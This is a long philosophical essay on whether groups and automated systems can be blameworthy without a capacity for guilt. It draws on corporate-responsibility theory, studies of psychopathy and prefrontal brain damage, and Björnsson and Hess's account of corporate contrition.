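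Thompson's account of blame starts from how individuals blame each other. The Ethics of Blaming and Praising Group Agents project at the University of Vienna warns that theories developed only from individual cases risk being anthropomorphic, and that philosophers often apply them to groups unchanged. Piovarchy's objections to Thompson rely partly on how people actually blame companies and governments. If the point of blame is to make its target care, then either blaming companies and governments has a different point or everyone who does it is making a mistake, and Thompson needs to explain this. People's blame also often subsides when a company apologises, tries to repair the relationship and signals that it will not repeat the wrong, and they do not seem to require the company to feel anything.

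Thompson might answer that people settle for less from companies because they cannot get more. That wouldn't address another of Piovarchy's objections, which is that what ends blame need not be what made it appropriate. Someone might feel guilty while planning to betray a friend, during the betrayal and afterwards, and understand perfectly well what it will do to her friend. She is plainly blameworthy, so blame can be appropriate even when it cannot produce that understanding because the person already has it.

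People also blame the dead, wrongdoers they know to be incorrigible, and politicians on television who cannot hear them. Sometimes a victim storms off and doesn't care what the wrongdoer has to say. Blame in these cases does little to align people's understanding. Piovarchy considers the replies that alignment might describe only the central cases of blame, or that, as Miranda Fricker has proposed, the person whose understanding changes might be someone other than the wrongdoer. But he thinks the exceptions eventually look more like counterexamples.

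They are perhaps weaker than he suggests, because a thing can have a function that it often fails to perform. A smoke alarm is for warning people, even when it goes off in an empty house. But the comparison does not help Thompson. An alarm that nobody can hear is useless, but it is not a false alarm if there is a fire. In the same way, even if blame is for making people care, and the committee cannot care, the committee might still have done what Tom blames it for.

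Piovarchy prefers the view that blame is a form of protest. A wrong can express an attitude that threatens the victim's moral standing, for instance that his safety does not count, and he or someone else protests against that attitude by blaming the wrongdoer. Tom addresses his protest to the committee, its members and his workmates. The protest doesn't require the committee to feel anything, and it can have a point even if everyone already agrees with him, just as people tell their spouses they love them when neither doubts it.

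The protest view makes better sense of blaming the dead, but it needs a further condition, because people protest against motorways and tax laws without blaming them. Protest counts as blame only if its target has expressed an objectionable attitude, and Piovarchy agrees that protesting against something that is not the case is pointless. So on the protest view, the discharge system's inability to feel guilt doesn't prevent us from blaming it, but the view leaves open whether the system took any attitude to the woman's safety.

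### Companies that could not have done otherwise

For groups, Piovarchy thinks the attitude can be found in how they make decisions. He describes several ways to build a company like ACME Co., which poisons a water supply because it cannot put anything before profit. Its constitution might make reasons that favour the environment inadmissible. It might dissolve the company if it ever sacrificed profit for the environment. Or it might send any proposal to do so through endless further steps until the members withdrew it. He calls these local structural deficits because they block some kinds of judgement or action but leave the rest of the company's agency intact.

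ACME is a problem for List and Pettit, who hold that a responsible agent must be able to judge its options morally and have the control to choose between them. A structural deficit can remove either ability, so their account would excuse ACME. Piovarchy imagines a villager in the Amazon whose trees ACME destroys and whose groundwater it pollutes, while it bribes officials to get away with it. If she learns that ACME's constitution prevents it from counting her health as a reason, she probably won't think she should stop blaming it. She would react differently if the government had forced ACME to dump the poison.

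Piovarchy explains the difference between ACME and Wonka Co. by what excuses have in common. Someone who fails to save a drowning child because he is tied up, cannot swim, or does not know the child is there has not shown that he thinks the child unimportant. On the attributionist view, that is why he is excused, and lack of control matters only because it usually means that a person has not shown such an attitude. This does not hold for ACME, which knows what the poison will do and dumps it anyway. Piovarchy argues that ACME therefore has the attitude that the harm is no reason to stop. Wonka Co. expresses no such attitude, because it doesn't understand its effluent.

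Piovarchy's argument relies heavily on knowledge. Neither company considers the villagers when it decides, and the main difference between the companies is that ACME understands what it is doing to the villagers. Someone who wants to blame the discharge system in the same way must therefore show that the system understood what a 4 per cent chance of serious harm meant for the woman, not just that it stored the number.

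Critics could say that the villager should be angry at someone else, perhaps the people who wrote the constitution. Or they could trace ACME's blame back to an earlier time when it could have kept its ability to respond to moral reasons. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, defends a version of tracing. He argues that a group is exempt from responsibility while it lacks the general ability to grasp moral reasons, relate them to its evidence or control its conduct accordingly. A rule that bans moral considerations from the agenda removes that ability. But if the group introduced the rule itself, then once it regains the ability, it can be held responsible for what it did in the meantime. De Haan thinks a group can always regain the ability in principle, because it can be reorganised in ways that a person cannot.

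Piovarchy replies that tracing is wrong about what ACME is blamed for. The villager blames ACME for poisoning her water, not (or not only) for failing years ago to protect its own moral abilities. Tracing can also assign too much blame. It seems to imply that someone who tries heroin once, knowing it might lead to addiction, is fully blameworthy for every wrong the addiction later causes.

The two accounts disagree about ACME as its founders built it. Piovarchy blames the company. De Haan says that if designers make a group amoral from the start, we can hold the designers responsible for what it does. By analogy, responsibility for the woman's fall would pass to the engineers who gave the discharge system its three questions, if the system never had the ability to consider others.

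Piovarchy also thinks that, other things being equal, an immoral decision is more attributable to a government if every voter supported it than if only 51 per cent did. On his view, if a group's procedure regularly overrides its members in the same direction, it works like a bias in the group, and people may blame the group more for that. If the results are haphazard, the group is less of an agent and more like a young child.

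The safety committee doesn't fit this scale very well. Its members voted unanimously against buying the guard, but A did so because of the cost, B because the guard seemed useless and C because the danger seemed slight. Nobody judged that Tom's safety was unimportant. Since they voted only on the purchase, the committee as a whole had no view about the danger. It would have expressed an objectionable attitude if it had judged the danger serious, the guard effective and the cost bearable, and still refused to buy the guard. It made no such judgments, so an attributionist might have to say that its later verdict against itself was mistaken.

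### Who has to be capable of guilt

Piovarchy accepts that companies cannot feel guilt and does not dispute Thompson's argument for this. He would reject the first step of the argument about the discharge system, that only an agent capable of guilt can be morally responsible. He acknowledges that some readers will take Thompson to have argued only that, if Strawson's approach is right, groups are not blameworthy, and will think that attributionists just deny that it is right. His objections to alignment are meant to give independent reasons for denying it. Someone who finds those objections weak will not learn from ACME how a committee could satisfy Strawson's conditions.

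Piovarchy also argues from fairness. Some philosophers think people deserve blame only for what they could have avoided, partly because blame makes them painfully recognize their own wrongdoing. A company cannot feel that pain, so this is no reason to spare it. Thompson exempts groups from blame because they cannot feel guilt, but Piovarchy thinks the same incapacity makes blaming them easier to justify. He has defended a control requirement elsewhere, and he mentions that one could keep it for people and drop it for groups.

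The argument is weaker than it seems, because being unable to suffer from blame doesn't make anyone deserve it. Blaming a group can also hurt its members. Blomberg and Petersson argue that even an innocent member can fittingly feel guilt, which is unpleasant, when others blame her group.

Hormio (2024), in *Collective Agents as Moral Actors*, concedes more to Thompson's side. She accepts that full moral agency involves moral emotions and does not claim it for companies, but she argues that a target of blame does not have to be a moral agent. It only has to be what she calls a moral actor, something that can maintain and express its own moral positions. In her example, each board member of an online retailer called Atlantis votes for two areas of investment, and health and safety gets too few votes. Even if every board member thinks safety matters, Atlantis has taken the position that its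 warehouse workers' health is not a priority, and Hormio thinks the workers can rightly blame it for that.

She distinguishes this from a moral message written on a stone. A stone can display a position, but arguing with it is pointless. Atlantis can change its position when someone raises a new moral concern, because its members can understand the concern and bring it into the company's decisions. If none of the members were moral agents, Hormio says, the company could not change its position or be a moral actor.

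This helps the safety committee but not the discharge system. Tom can argue with A, B and C, and they can put his argument on the agenda. None of the hospital's three models is a moral agent, and the 5 per cent threshold will stay the same until an engineer changes it. Hormio allows that artificial intelligence might become a moral actor as it grows more sophisticated, but it would presumably need another source for the responsiveness that companies get from their members.

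De Haan also relies on members, but he gives emotion a smaller role. He argues that people need moral emotions because these help them recognise moral reasons and other people's interests. A group needs only members who can recognise these things and bring them into its decisions. The ability is enough, and members can have it even if they rarely use it, just as a law firm that never settles a case is still able to settle one. So the committee can be a moral agent without feeling guilt itself, but the discharge system has no members with this ability.

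But if emotions matter only because they help people recognise moral reasons, a system that recognises those reasons in another way might not need emotions, even in its parts. De Haan himself says that agents can acquire moral knowledge through reasoning, imagination or even testimony, as well as through feeling. It is unclear whether this knowledge would be enough for moral responsibility without any capacity for guilt, and the same question arises about some people.

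## People who judge right and wrong without feeling guilt

Some adults lose most of their capacity for guilt when a burst blood vessel or an operation on a tumour damages the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low down at the front of the brain. Their intelligence usually survives, and they can still say what people generally consider right and wrong. Psychopaths also seem to feel little or no guilt, though many may never have felt any. If moral responsibility requires the capacity for guilt, both groups should be exempt, or nearly exempt, from blame. That would be easier to accept if they could not tell right from wrong, and psychologists have tested whether they can.

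### Adults who lost the capacity for guilt

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with this kind of brain damage. A neuropsychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated each patient's capacity for guilt in everyday life from interviews and relatives' reports. Five patients were severely impaired and one mildly. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and with twelve patients whose damage had spared the regions thought to matter for emotion.

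Each participant read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would take the action each one proposed. Eighteen had nothing to do with morality. In another 11, the action harmed somebody at a distance, for instance by switching a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The other 21 involved more direct harm, such as pushing a person off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

The patients answered like everyone else on the non-moral scenarios, the distant harms, and the eight direct harms that healthy people found easy. For example, every patient refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed only on the remaining 13 scenarios, which also divided the comparison groups. One of these asked whether they would smother their own baby to save several other people. On these 13 scenarios, the odds that a patient would say yes were 4.7 times those for a healthy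 person.

Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew explicit norms, such as saving lives and not harming people, and that this was enough for the easy cases. When those two norms conflicted, healthy people also felt a strong aversion to doing the harm, and the patients did not. The researchers conclude that emotion is necessary for normal judgement in these cases. But utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences, would defend many of the patients' unusual answers, so those answers are little evidence that the patients could not tell right from wrong.

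The patients' treatment of intentions is more troubling. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of research on brain damage, such patients tend to judge an action by its outcome and give too little weight to whether the harm was attempted or accidental. Someone who judged that way would have trouble with Strawson's example, because treading on a hand by accident and doing it out of contempt can hurt equally. So the damage may weaken a person's grasp of other people's quality of will, even if he still knows that harming people is wrong. It isn't clear that the loss of guilt causes this, because the review suggests that these patients have difficulty with anything beyond their immediate experience, including intentions.

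It is also unclear how much the scenarios reveal about judgement. Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you…?", and a patient might say that he would smother the baby while thinking it wrong. Choice and judgement do seem to differ in a related group, people with high levels of psychopathic traits, according to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*.

In 1991 Saver and Damasio described a patient with "acquired sociopathy" who behaved badly in daily life after damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, although he could still recall social norms and reason about them. If such cases are typical, losing guilt harms people's conduct more than their knowledge of morality.

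People with this damage also still respond in some ways to being wronged. Koenigs and colleagues mention an Ultimatum Game experiment, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Patients with this damage rejected unfair offers unusually often, which the researchers attributed to poorly controlled frustration, expressed as anger. If some of that anger was resentment and not just frustration, a person can demand fair treatment from others while feeling little guilt when he treats them unfairly.

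All six patients in the main study suffered their injuries as adults, so they had learned morality with their emotions intact and may have been drawing on what they had learned. Damage early in life seems to have worse effects. In 1999 Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar injuries as infants, and whose moral reasoning and behaviour were both poor. According to the review *The neurobiology of moral sense*, early damage can disturb the development of moral judgement and lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it.

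People may therefore need moral emotions to come to understand morality, but not to keep understanding it. Two cases are not much evidence, though, and an injury in infancy could disrupt moral learning in ways unrelated to guilt. Psychopaths are a more useful test, because there are many more of them and they usually have no such injury.

### Whether psychopaths know right from wrong

Clinicians often diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which they complete from interviews and records. It covers lack of remorse or guilt, but also shallow emotions, superficial charm, impulsiveness and criminal history. A high score therefore does not prove that someone is incapable of guilt, and people with different personalities can get the same score.

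The best-known evidence that psychopaths misunderstand morality comes from a study that James Blair published in 1995. It tested whether they could distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting a waiter, from conventions, such as not wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Most people think that hitting the waiter would be wrong even if the restaurant allowed it, but that pyjamas would then be fine. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that Blair's participants, who were psychiatric patients with the legal classification "psychopathic disorder", struggled to make this distinction.

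In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) point out that adult psychopaths in this research call most of the acts forbidden, including the harmless ones, whereas juveniles call most of them permissible. A lack of emotion does not easily explain opposite errors at different ages. Cima and colleagues also object that the scenarios were meant for children. An adult in a secure hospital also has a motive to condemn everything if he thinks this will impress the staff.

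Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove that motive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012). They gave 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the test, so that nobody could do well by condemning every act. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but their IQs and some components of psychopathy helped to predict it. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too weak to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong, which is more cautious than saying that they do know.

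Cima and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion. They gave 21 dilemmas, taken from the same set that Koenigs and colleagues had used, to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. In a separate stress test, the psychopaths' levels of the stress hormone cortisol did not rise significantly, although those of the other two groups did. Yet all three groups gave similar answers to the dilemmas, and all three were more willing to cause harm at a distance than up close. The researchers also asked how important it was to keep promises or not to steal, partly to find out whether the psychopaths were lying, and again found no significant difference. (This is a weak check, since a man who lied about the dilemmas could lie about promises too.)

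The title of Cima and colleagues' paper claims more than a study of 14 psychopaths can establish. In several of the dilemmas where causing harm would benefit others, the psychopaths were more willing to cause it than the healthy men and the other offenders were, by 20 to 40 percentage points in four dilemmas. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real one. Cima and colleagues also asked "Would you…?", so their findings concern judgement only indirectly.

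Larger bodies of data do show a difference. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants and found a small but statistically significant relation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) reports the correlations as 0.10 for tests of moral reasoning and 0.16 for sacrificial dilemmas. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy is associated with 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers on moral reasoning and less than 3 per cent on the dilemmas.

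The 2017 paper also reports a new study of 191 undergraduates. Students who described themselves as selfish, uncaring and manipulative were somewhat less likely to reason from general moral principles (a correlation of −0.29). But coldheartedness, which the researchers associated with a lack of anxiety and empathy, was almost unrelated to any of their measures of moral judgement. This is weak evidence against the idea that missing emotions explain the difference. The results for the dilemmas are less informative, because students' answers to one dilemma poorly predicted their answers to the others.

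*Beyond Trolleyology*, however, describes the link between psychopathy and utilitarian answers as well replicated, and tries to explain it. Someone might agree to push a man off a bridge to save five people because he cares a great deal about the five, cares little about the rule against killing, or is generally quick to act. The paper reviews studies that separate these explanations. They repeatedly found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to moral norms. In several samples, these people also gave less weight to consequences, so their "utilitarian" answers probably don't come from concern for the greater number.

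This is compatible with the meta-analysis, since an effect can be both reliable and small. Overall psychopathy scores may also hide some of the effect. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite decisions, which would partly cancel out in an overall score. On simpler tasks there is often no difference. The Psychonomic Society's *We need to talk about Kevin (and psychopathy)*, an article about brain scans of roughly 250 imprisoned men, notes that psychopathic people very often classify things like theft and charity as others do.

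So Blair's result has not held up as evidence that people with little guilt are generally unable to recognise moral wrongs. There is better evidence that they have a modest tendency to give moral norms less weight. It would be a mistake to defend the requirement of guilt by claiming that they cannot tell right from wrong.

It can still be defended, because most of these tests show only that psychopaths can identify what other people call wrong. A tourist can learn which gestures offend the locals without finding them offensive. Perhaps a psychopath knows in the same way that theft is wrong. Cima and colleagues' dilemmas count somewhat against this, since they have no standard answer to memorise. But a person might also reach an ordinary answer by guessing what most people would say, and it is hard to design a questionnaire that would detect this.

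### Whether a psychopath is to blame

Suppose a psychopath named Ray steals morphine from his neighbour, who has bone cancer, and sells it. He knows she will be in agony until the pharmacy opens on Monday. If asked whether it was wrong to take the morphine, he would say yes. But he never feels guilty about it, and he never sees her pain as a reason not to take it.

Piovarchy notes that Gary Watson and Dana Nelkin, among others, take psychopaths to be excused. Watson's account of blame as a form of communication suggests one reason. When the neighbour blames Ray, she demands that he recognise her claim on him. He understands her words but cannot see that her pain gives her any claim, so she cannot sensibly address the demand to him.

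Watson's argument depends heavily on the idea that reactive attitudes are messages. *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* (Knudsen 2023) cites David Beglin's observation that some of these attitudes, such as hurt feelings and forgiveness, have no obvious communicative purpose. The neighbour might lie awake resenting Ray without wanting to tell him anything. Even if blame is a message, Watson needs a further argument to show that being unable to receive it makes Ray undeserving of it.

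Nelkin bases her case on fairness. She and David Brink argue that people are blameworthy only if they had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong, which requires the ability to recognise the reasons against what they did. If Ray was unable to see that pain matters morally, it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring it.

But Ray could have left the bottle alone, and would have if a nurse had been in the room. He may still have been unable to leave it for his neighbour's sake. Nelkin therefore has to hold that a fair opportunity includes being able to do the right thing for the right reason. Her opponents will find this too generous to Ray, who knew what he was doing and could have stopped. The experiments also make it less certain that he was unable to recognise the moral reasons.

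Neil Levy argues that psychopaths deserve much less blame than other offenders, even if they know what morality requires. Persons can suffer a special kind of harm because they remember their past and plan for their future. Levy thinks psychopaths are bad at this sort of mental time travel and so don't fully understand what it is to be a person. If so, Ray's theft expresses less contempt than the same theft by someone who understood what he was doing to his victim.

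That argument relies on a disputed account of psychopaths' minds. It also applies to some harms better than to others. Ruining a person's career disrupts her plans for the future, and a psychopath might not see why that is so bad. But Ray doesn't need a theory of persons to know that untreated bone cancer hurts, and the pain is the main reason that what he did to his neighbour was wrong.

Matthew Talbert, whom Knudsen counts among the attributionists, disagrees. He holds that Ray is blameworthy because he knows he will cause pain and treats that as no reason to stop. Ray may have no concept of moral standing, and so be unable to think that his neighbour's standing does not matter. But he can still judge that her pain is no reason to leave the bottle, and for an attributionist that judgement is enough for blame, as it was with ACME.

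Talbert's critics can object that giving no weight to something differs from judging that it has no weight. A lawnmower gives no weight to a hedgehog in the grass, but it hasn't judged that hedgehogs don't matter. Unlike a lawnmower, Ray thought about the price of morphine and when his neighbour would be asleep, and he knew about her pain the whole time. But if he is unable to see pain as a reason, it may be more accurate to say that he missed that reason than that he rejected it.

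The evidence about psychopaths' moral knowledge matters here. If Ray recognises that her pain makes the theft wrong and takes the bottle anyway, he has set that reason aside, and Talbert's description fits him well. If he has only learned that other people disapprove, he is closer to the tourist, and the case for excusing him is stronger. The experiments fit the first possibility somewhat better, but they don't rule out the second. Neither description mentions whether he can feel guilt. Philosophers who want to excuse Ray usually point to what he cannot understand, so guilt matters to their arguments only if he would need it to understand.

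A patient who lost the capacity for guilt at fifty may well remember why other people's pain used to matter to him, so it is harder to excuse him by saying that he cannot see moral reasons. A better excuse would be that the damage had weakened his control over his actions.

### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

David Shoemaker thinks it is a mistake to look for a single answer to whether someone like Ray is responsible. In *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), he considers people with mania, autism, mild intellectual disability or psychopathy, and argues that there are three kinds of responsibility, each of which requires different abilities. Knudsen summarises them roughly as follows:

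| | What others assess | How they respond | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | character | admiration or disdain | emotions and values that are fairly coherent over time |
| Accountability | regard for others | gratitude or resentment | empathy, and the ability to act for another's good |
| Answerability | judgement | approval or disapproval | abstraction, deliberation and communication |

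Knudsen illustrates attributability with Mike, whose parents abandoned him as a child and who beats his partner in fits of jealousy. Mike knows that this is wrong, regrets it and has spent years in therapy, but he cannot stop. Knudsen thinks that people may rightly disdain him for his violence, although his efforts to change should soften their reaction. Ray, by contrast, can control his actions but feels no remorse.

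If Ray has no empathy, he is not accountable on this scheme, and his neighbour's resentment is misplaced. He can still be answerable, since he had reasons for taking the morphine and could explain them, and others can disapprove of his judgement. They may also disdain his character. Watson and Talbert are each partly right, because Ray is exempt from one kind of responsibility but not from the others.

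The neighbour might not accept this division. She has spent a weekend in agony, and she is likely to resent Ray more when she learns that he felt nothing. To tell her that disapproval is fitting but resentment is not, Shoemaker has to show that resentment is a response to poor regard from someone who could have done better, and attributionists deny this. Disapproving of a judgement also may not amount to blame, since people disapprove of a bad chess move without blaming the player. Knudsen is not certain that ordinary emotion words follow these distinctions, but he does not think his argument depends on that.

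If Shoemaker is right, the claim that responsibility requires guilt is too simple. Guilt might be necessary for accountability, since it resembles resentment turned on oneself. But that would need an argument, because accountability on his scheme requires empathy, and a person could conceivably have empathy without guilt. Nothing in the table suggests that an agent must be able to feel guilt to be answerable.

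### Groups that resemble psychopaths

List and Pettit mention the possible analogy between a group agent and a psychopath in their 2011 book, as Thompson points out in a note to *The Moral Agency of Group Agents*. According to Piovarchy, Frank Hindriks and Joel Bakan have drawn the comparison too. The comparison makes sense because a company can make plans, follow rules and understand what its products do to people, while itself feeling nothing for those people.

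Knudsen calls groups "group psychopaths" if they can deliberate and decide but cannot recognise or respond to moral reasons. One of his examples is a paramilitary unit whose only goal is to eliminate the enemy. The soldiers may be capable of moral thought, but the way the unit makes decisions excludes it. Another example, which he takes from Larry May, is a corporation whose employees have accepted the aim of maximising profit so thoroughly that their own moral values have no effect at work. They never raise moral objections, even though the corporation's rules don't forbid it.

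Philosophers disagree about such groups much as they do about Ray. Stephanie Collins argues that a collective whose constitution prevents it from taking in moral reasons has no obligations and cannot be blameworthy, and she compares it to a child. Pettit holds that being able to give and ask for reasons is enough. Knudsen applies Shoemaker's scheme and concludes that a group psychopath is not accountable, because it is incapable of regard for others, but is still answerable. Its actions come from a working capacity for judgement, and its members could in principle give the reasons for them, so people can fittingly disapprove of what it decides.

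He distinguishes this from disapproval of the group's character using the example of a charity that is generally committed to helping people in need. Its executives vote to give the senior staff excessive severance packages. The decision does not express the charity's culture, but the charity still has to answer for it.

Knudsen rejects the objection that this kind of disapproval is only Strawson's objective attitude, which treats a group psychopath as just something to manage or avoid. On Knudsen's view, people who take a reactive attitude to a group treat it as having a say in how such decisions ought to go, so its conduct can give them reason to question their own. People who take the objective attitude may regret what the group did, but they give it no such say. This is a real difference in how people see a group, but it is less clear whether a group that cannot recognise moral reasons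 deserves a say about morality. Collins would deny that it does.

The comparison with psychopaths can also mislead, because Knudsen's group psychopaths lack much more than guilt. The safety committee's members can bring moral reasons into its decisions, so it is not a group psychopath by his definition. Its lack of guilt is no reason to exempt it from answerability. Human psychopaths may not fit the definition well either, since many identify moral wrongs about as well as other people do.

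The hospital's discharge system fits it better in one respect, since the system cannot take a patient's fear as a reason. But the system is probably not answerable in Knudsen's sense. It could print out the grounds for a discharge, but it has no members who could defend them against objections. The engineers could explain why they chose the threshold, but then they would be answering for their own decision.

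Knudsen also suggests that when a formal procedure controls a group from above, blame falls mainly on whatever controls the group, not on the group as a whole. In the paramilitary unit, the controller might be the command. In the discharge system, it is a short program that checks three answers. Nobody would blame the program, so blame would more naturally pass to whoever wrote it.

The committee and the discharge system have never felt guilt, unlike a patient who lost the capacity for it in middle age. But the committee's members learned morality as most people do, with the help of guilt and other feelings, and they can apply what they learned to cases that no rule anticipated. In that respect, the committee is more like the patient than like someone who never felt guilt. The discharge system's rules also came from people who had such feelings, but the system can only apply those rules as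 written.

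## A company that apologises: what would count as its guilt

A company can apologise, pay its victims and change its ways while everyone who works there thinks it did nothing wrong. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, argue that such an apology may be sincere, though most people would call it insincere. Their reason is that a company can have what they call a moral equivalent of guilt, a state that functions as guilt does in every way that moral agency requires. They leave open whether this state is guilt in the full sense.

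Their example is an invented chemical manufacturer called Acme, which wants to make money and also to be environmentally responsible. It is a different company from Piovarchy's ACME Co., which cannot put anything before profit.

### How Acme's commitments differ from its staff's

Suppose Acme's board is considering whether to make steel additives. The directors are supposed to reason from the company's existing commitments rather than their own preferences. They may conclude that Acme ranks profit above the environment, even if every one of them personally puts the environment first. The staff then carry out the decision, as people in most jobs carry out some policies they dislike.

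The way votes on connected questions combine led the safety committee to buy a guard that nobody wanted. Acme departs from its directors' wishes for a more ordinary reason: "What should Acme do?" is a different question from "What do I want?" Björnsson and Hess also mention that junior staff draw up the options, so a board of environmentalists may approve a dirty design because it never saw the cleaner one.

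On this view, the commitments belong to Acme because they guide what it does, change in response to new information and more or less fit together. They are "rational equivalents" of beliefs, desires and intentions because they fill every role that rational agency requires of those states.

Björnsson and Hess argue that Acme can be free even though its members control everything it does. They compare it to a person, whose brain events influence everything she does, but who is still responsible if her own commitments largely shape those events. The comparison is limited because members, unlike neurons, can resign or leak a memo to a newspaper. But it shows that depending on one's parts is not enough to remove responsibility.

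### Six features of guilt

Björnsson and Hess use the same method for guilt as for belief. They describe the state by what brings it about and what it leads to, ask which of these features moral agency might need, and then look for something in a company that has them. They begin with a list of what usually goes with guilt:

1. The agent believes it is to blame for something bad, because the harm came from its ill will or lack of proper regard.
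2. It attends to its own fault.
3. It feels sadness and regret, perhaps mixed with anger at itself, and is ready to be submissive.
4. It is disposed to hold itself responsible. It expresses regret, puts up with treatment that would otherwise be disrespectful, and takes on the costs of compensation or penance.
5. It is disposed to change its ways and to show that it is willing to.
6. It feels that these reactions are appropriate to what it did, and they are at least partly direct, so they don't come only from a calculation that contrition will pay.

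They do not offer this as a definition, since full guilt may include things that moral agency does not require. They also give a matching list for indignation, which tends to soften when the wrongdoer expresses guilt and is willing to change. That fits the idea that to blame someone is to demand guilt from them.

Any company can pay compensation or issue a statement of regret. The harder question is whether it can do so for the right reasons and notice when it should. Björnsson and Hess draw on the philosopher Paul Russell, who thinks moral emotions serve two functions that beliefs about right and wrong cannot serve alone.

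The first is to provide a direct motive. Someone who feels guilty about hurting a friend wants to put it right even if nobody will ever find out. Russell compares people who lack moral feelings to people who cannot feel fear. A fearless skater can work out that the ice is thin, but knowing this doesn't hold her back as it would anyone else. The worry is that companies respond only to fines and bad publicity, and never to the wrong itself.

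The second job is to make agents sensitive to moral facts. Guilt and sympathy draw a person's attention to whoever got hurt and keep it there despite other demands. A company without anything similar might not notice that it was facing a moral choice. The discharge system had this problem, because nothing in it picked out the woman's fear of being alone as important, even though a nurse had written it down.

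### Policies, offices and culture

In the story, Acme is making good money from steel additives when a competitor, B-Corp, accuses it of polluting the river beside its plant. The accusation is detailed, and the public is outraged. Acme quickly investigates and finds that its new line uses the polluting chemicals, that the line's design lacks safety measures that would have kept them out of the river, and that the plant has been using more solvent than it should. The board votes unanimously that Acme is responsible.

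Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. It becomes almost grovelling on other environmental issues, gives money to causes connected with the river, and starts the slow, expensive work of assessing the damage so that it can clean up.

Björnsson and Hess match this to their list. The vote supplies the belief and the inquiries supply the attention. The reprimands are Acme's anger at itself, the grovelling is its submissiveness, and the donations are its penance. The staff can do all of this while privately thinking the whole affair is a mistake.

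The match is loosest for the first feature of guilt, the belief that the harm came from ill will or lack of regard. The board voted only that Acme was responsible for the pollution, and a driver can accept that his car broke a fence without thinking he was careless. Nothing prevents the board from also taking the position that Acme paid too little attention to the river when it approved the design, which would bring the board closer to guilt.

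A policy could supply the direct motive. Suppose Acme has a rule of apologising to and compensating people whenever it is responsible for harming them. Once the board accepts responsibility, employees write the letters and send the money under that rule, and nobody has to ask whether this will help sales. Acme may have adopted the rule years ago to protect its image, but Björnsson and Hess point out that people may have evolved to take responsibility for equally strategic reasons. We don't conclude from this that a man who apologises to his sister is calculating.

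This is a good reply about the origin of the policy. But a board can quickly vote to repeal a policy, and a person can't get rid of guilt that way. If the clean-up threatened Acme's dividend and the board dropped the rule at once, the rule would look strategic after all. Björnsson and Hess accept that a company's reactions can be more or less deeply built into it, and that they are normally deeper when the staff have similar feelings, but they think the reactions can be robust enough without those feelings. Whether that is true of a particular company depends on what it does when apologising and making amends become expensive.

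Acme can make itself sensitive to moral facts by giving some employees the job of noticing them. It already employs people who are good at spotting opportunities for profit, and it can also employ people who are good at spotting breaches of its moral standards. It can give them enough authority that the board has to deal with what they report. Promotions and penalties can keep everyone else attentive to breaches, just as they keep people attentive to costs.

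Culture may do some of both jobs. After the scandal, many employees become more careful with solvents and more patient with cleaner methods, without deciding to. Their colleagues tolerate or encourage this, and after a while it becomes the normal way to work at Acme. The board can't easily repeal the habit because it never adopted it as a policy.

Then a fuller investigation finds that B-Corp's own plant polluted the river, and the evidence suggests that B-Corp accused Acme to escape blame. Acme withdraws its apologies and publishes the findings, and its departments consider increasingly aggressive ways to retaliate as B-Corp denies everything. For Björnsson and Hess, this is Acme's equivalent of indignation. Acme's contrition ends when it stops believing that it did wrong, as a person's guilt normally would. But a firm that had apologised only to protect its image would also have withdrawn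 the apology, so this part of the story is weak evidence that Acme's contrition was direct.

Indignant people often want the wrongdoer to be pained by what he did, and Acme cannot feel pain. Björnsson and Hess deny that a moral agent must be able to. They add that a company in Acme's position suffers something comparable, because its new values conflict with habits and commitments it built on the old ones. They think this conflict can satisfy indignation as well as pain can, since it is disruptive and the company wants to avoid it. People who live by the river may disagree. Replacing accounting software can also disrupt a company, and nobody regards that disruption as atonement.

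### If the argument proves too much

Björnsson and Hess conclude that if their kind of argument shows that companies can have their own equivalents of beliefs and desires, it also shows that companies can have moral equivalents of guilt. They concede that some readers will take this as a refutation of functionalism about moral agency, which explains the states that moral agents need by what those states do. These readers will argue that functionalism is false if it implies that a chemical firm can be contrite.

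Anyone who takes this route may have to give up the safety committee's beliefs as well as corporate guilt, because the case for those beliefs also rests largely on what the committee's judgements do. Many people would prefer to say that companies have beliefs but no guilt. Björnsson and Hess challenge them to explain why the argument works for beliefs but not for guilt. One attempt was Thompson's point that guilt is directed at agents and not at propositions. The more popular answer is that guilt, unlike belief, has to be felt.

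### Guilt that the staff feel for the company

Perhaps the feeling could come from the staff. People are often ashamed or proud of what their employer did, even if they had no part in it. Gilbert holds that members can be jointly committed to feeling remorse. Deborah Tollefsen suggests that employees can have vicarious feelings about what the company did. Bill Wringe emphasises conduct, saying that members can be jointly committed to acting as remorseful people do, by compensating victims and preventing a repeat.

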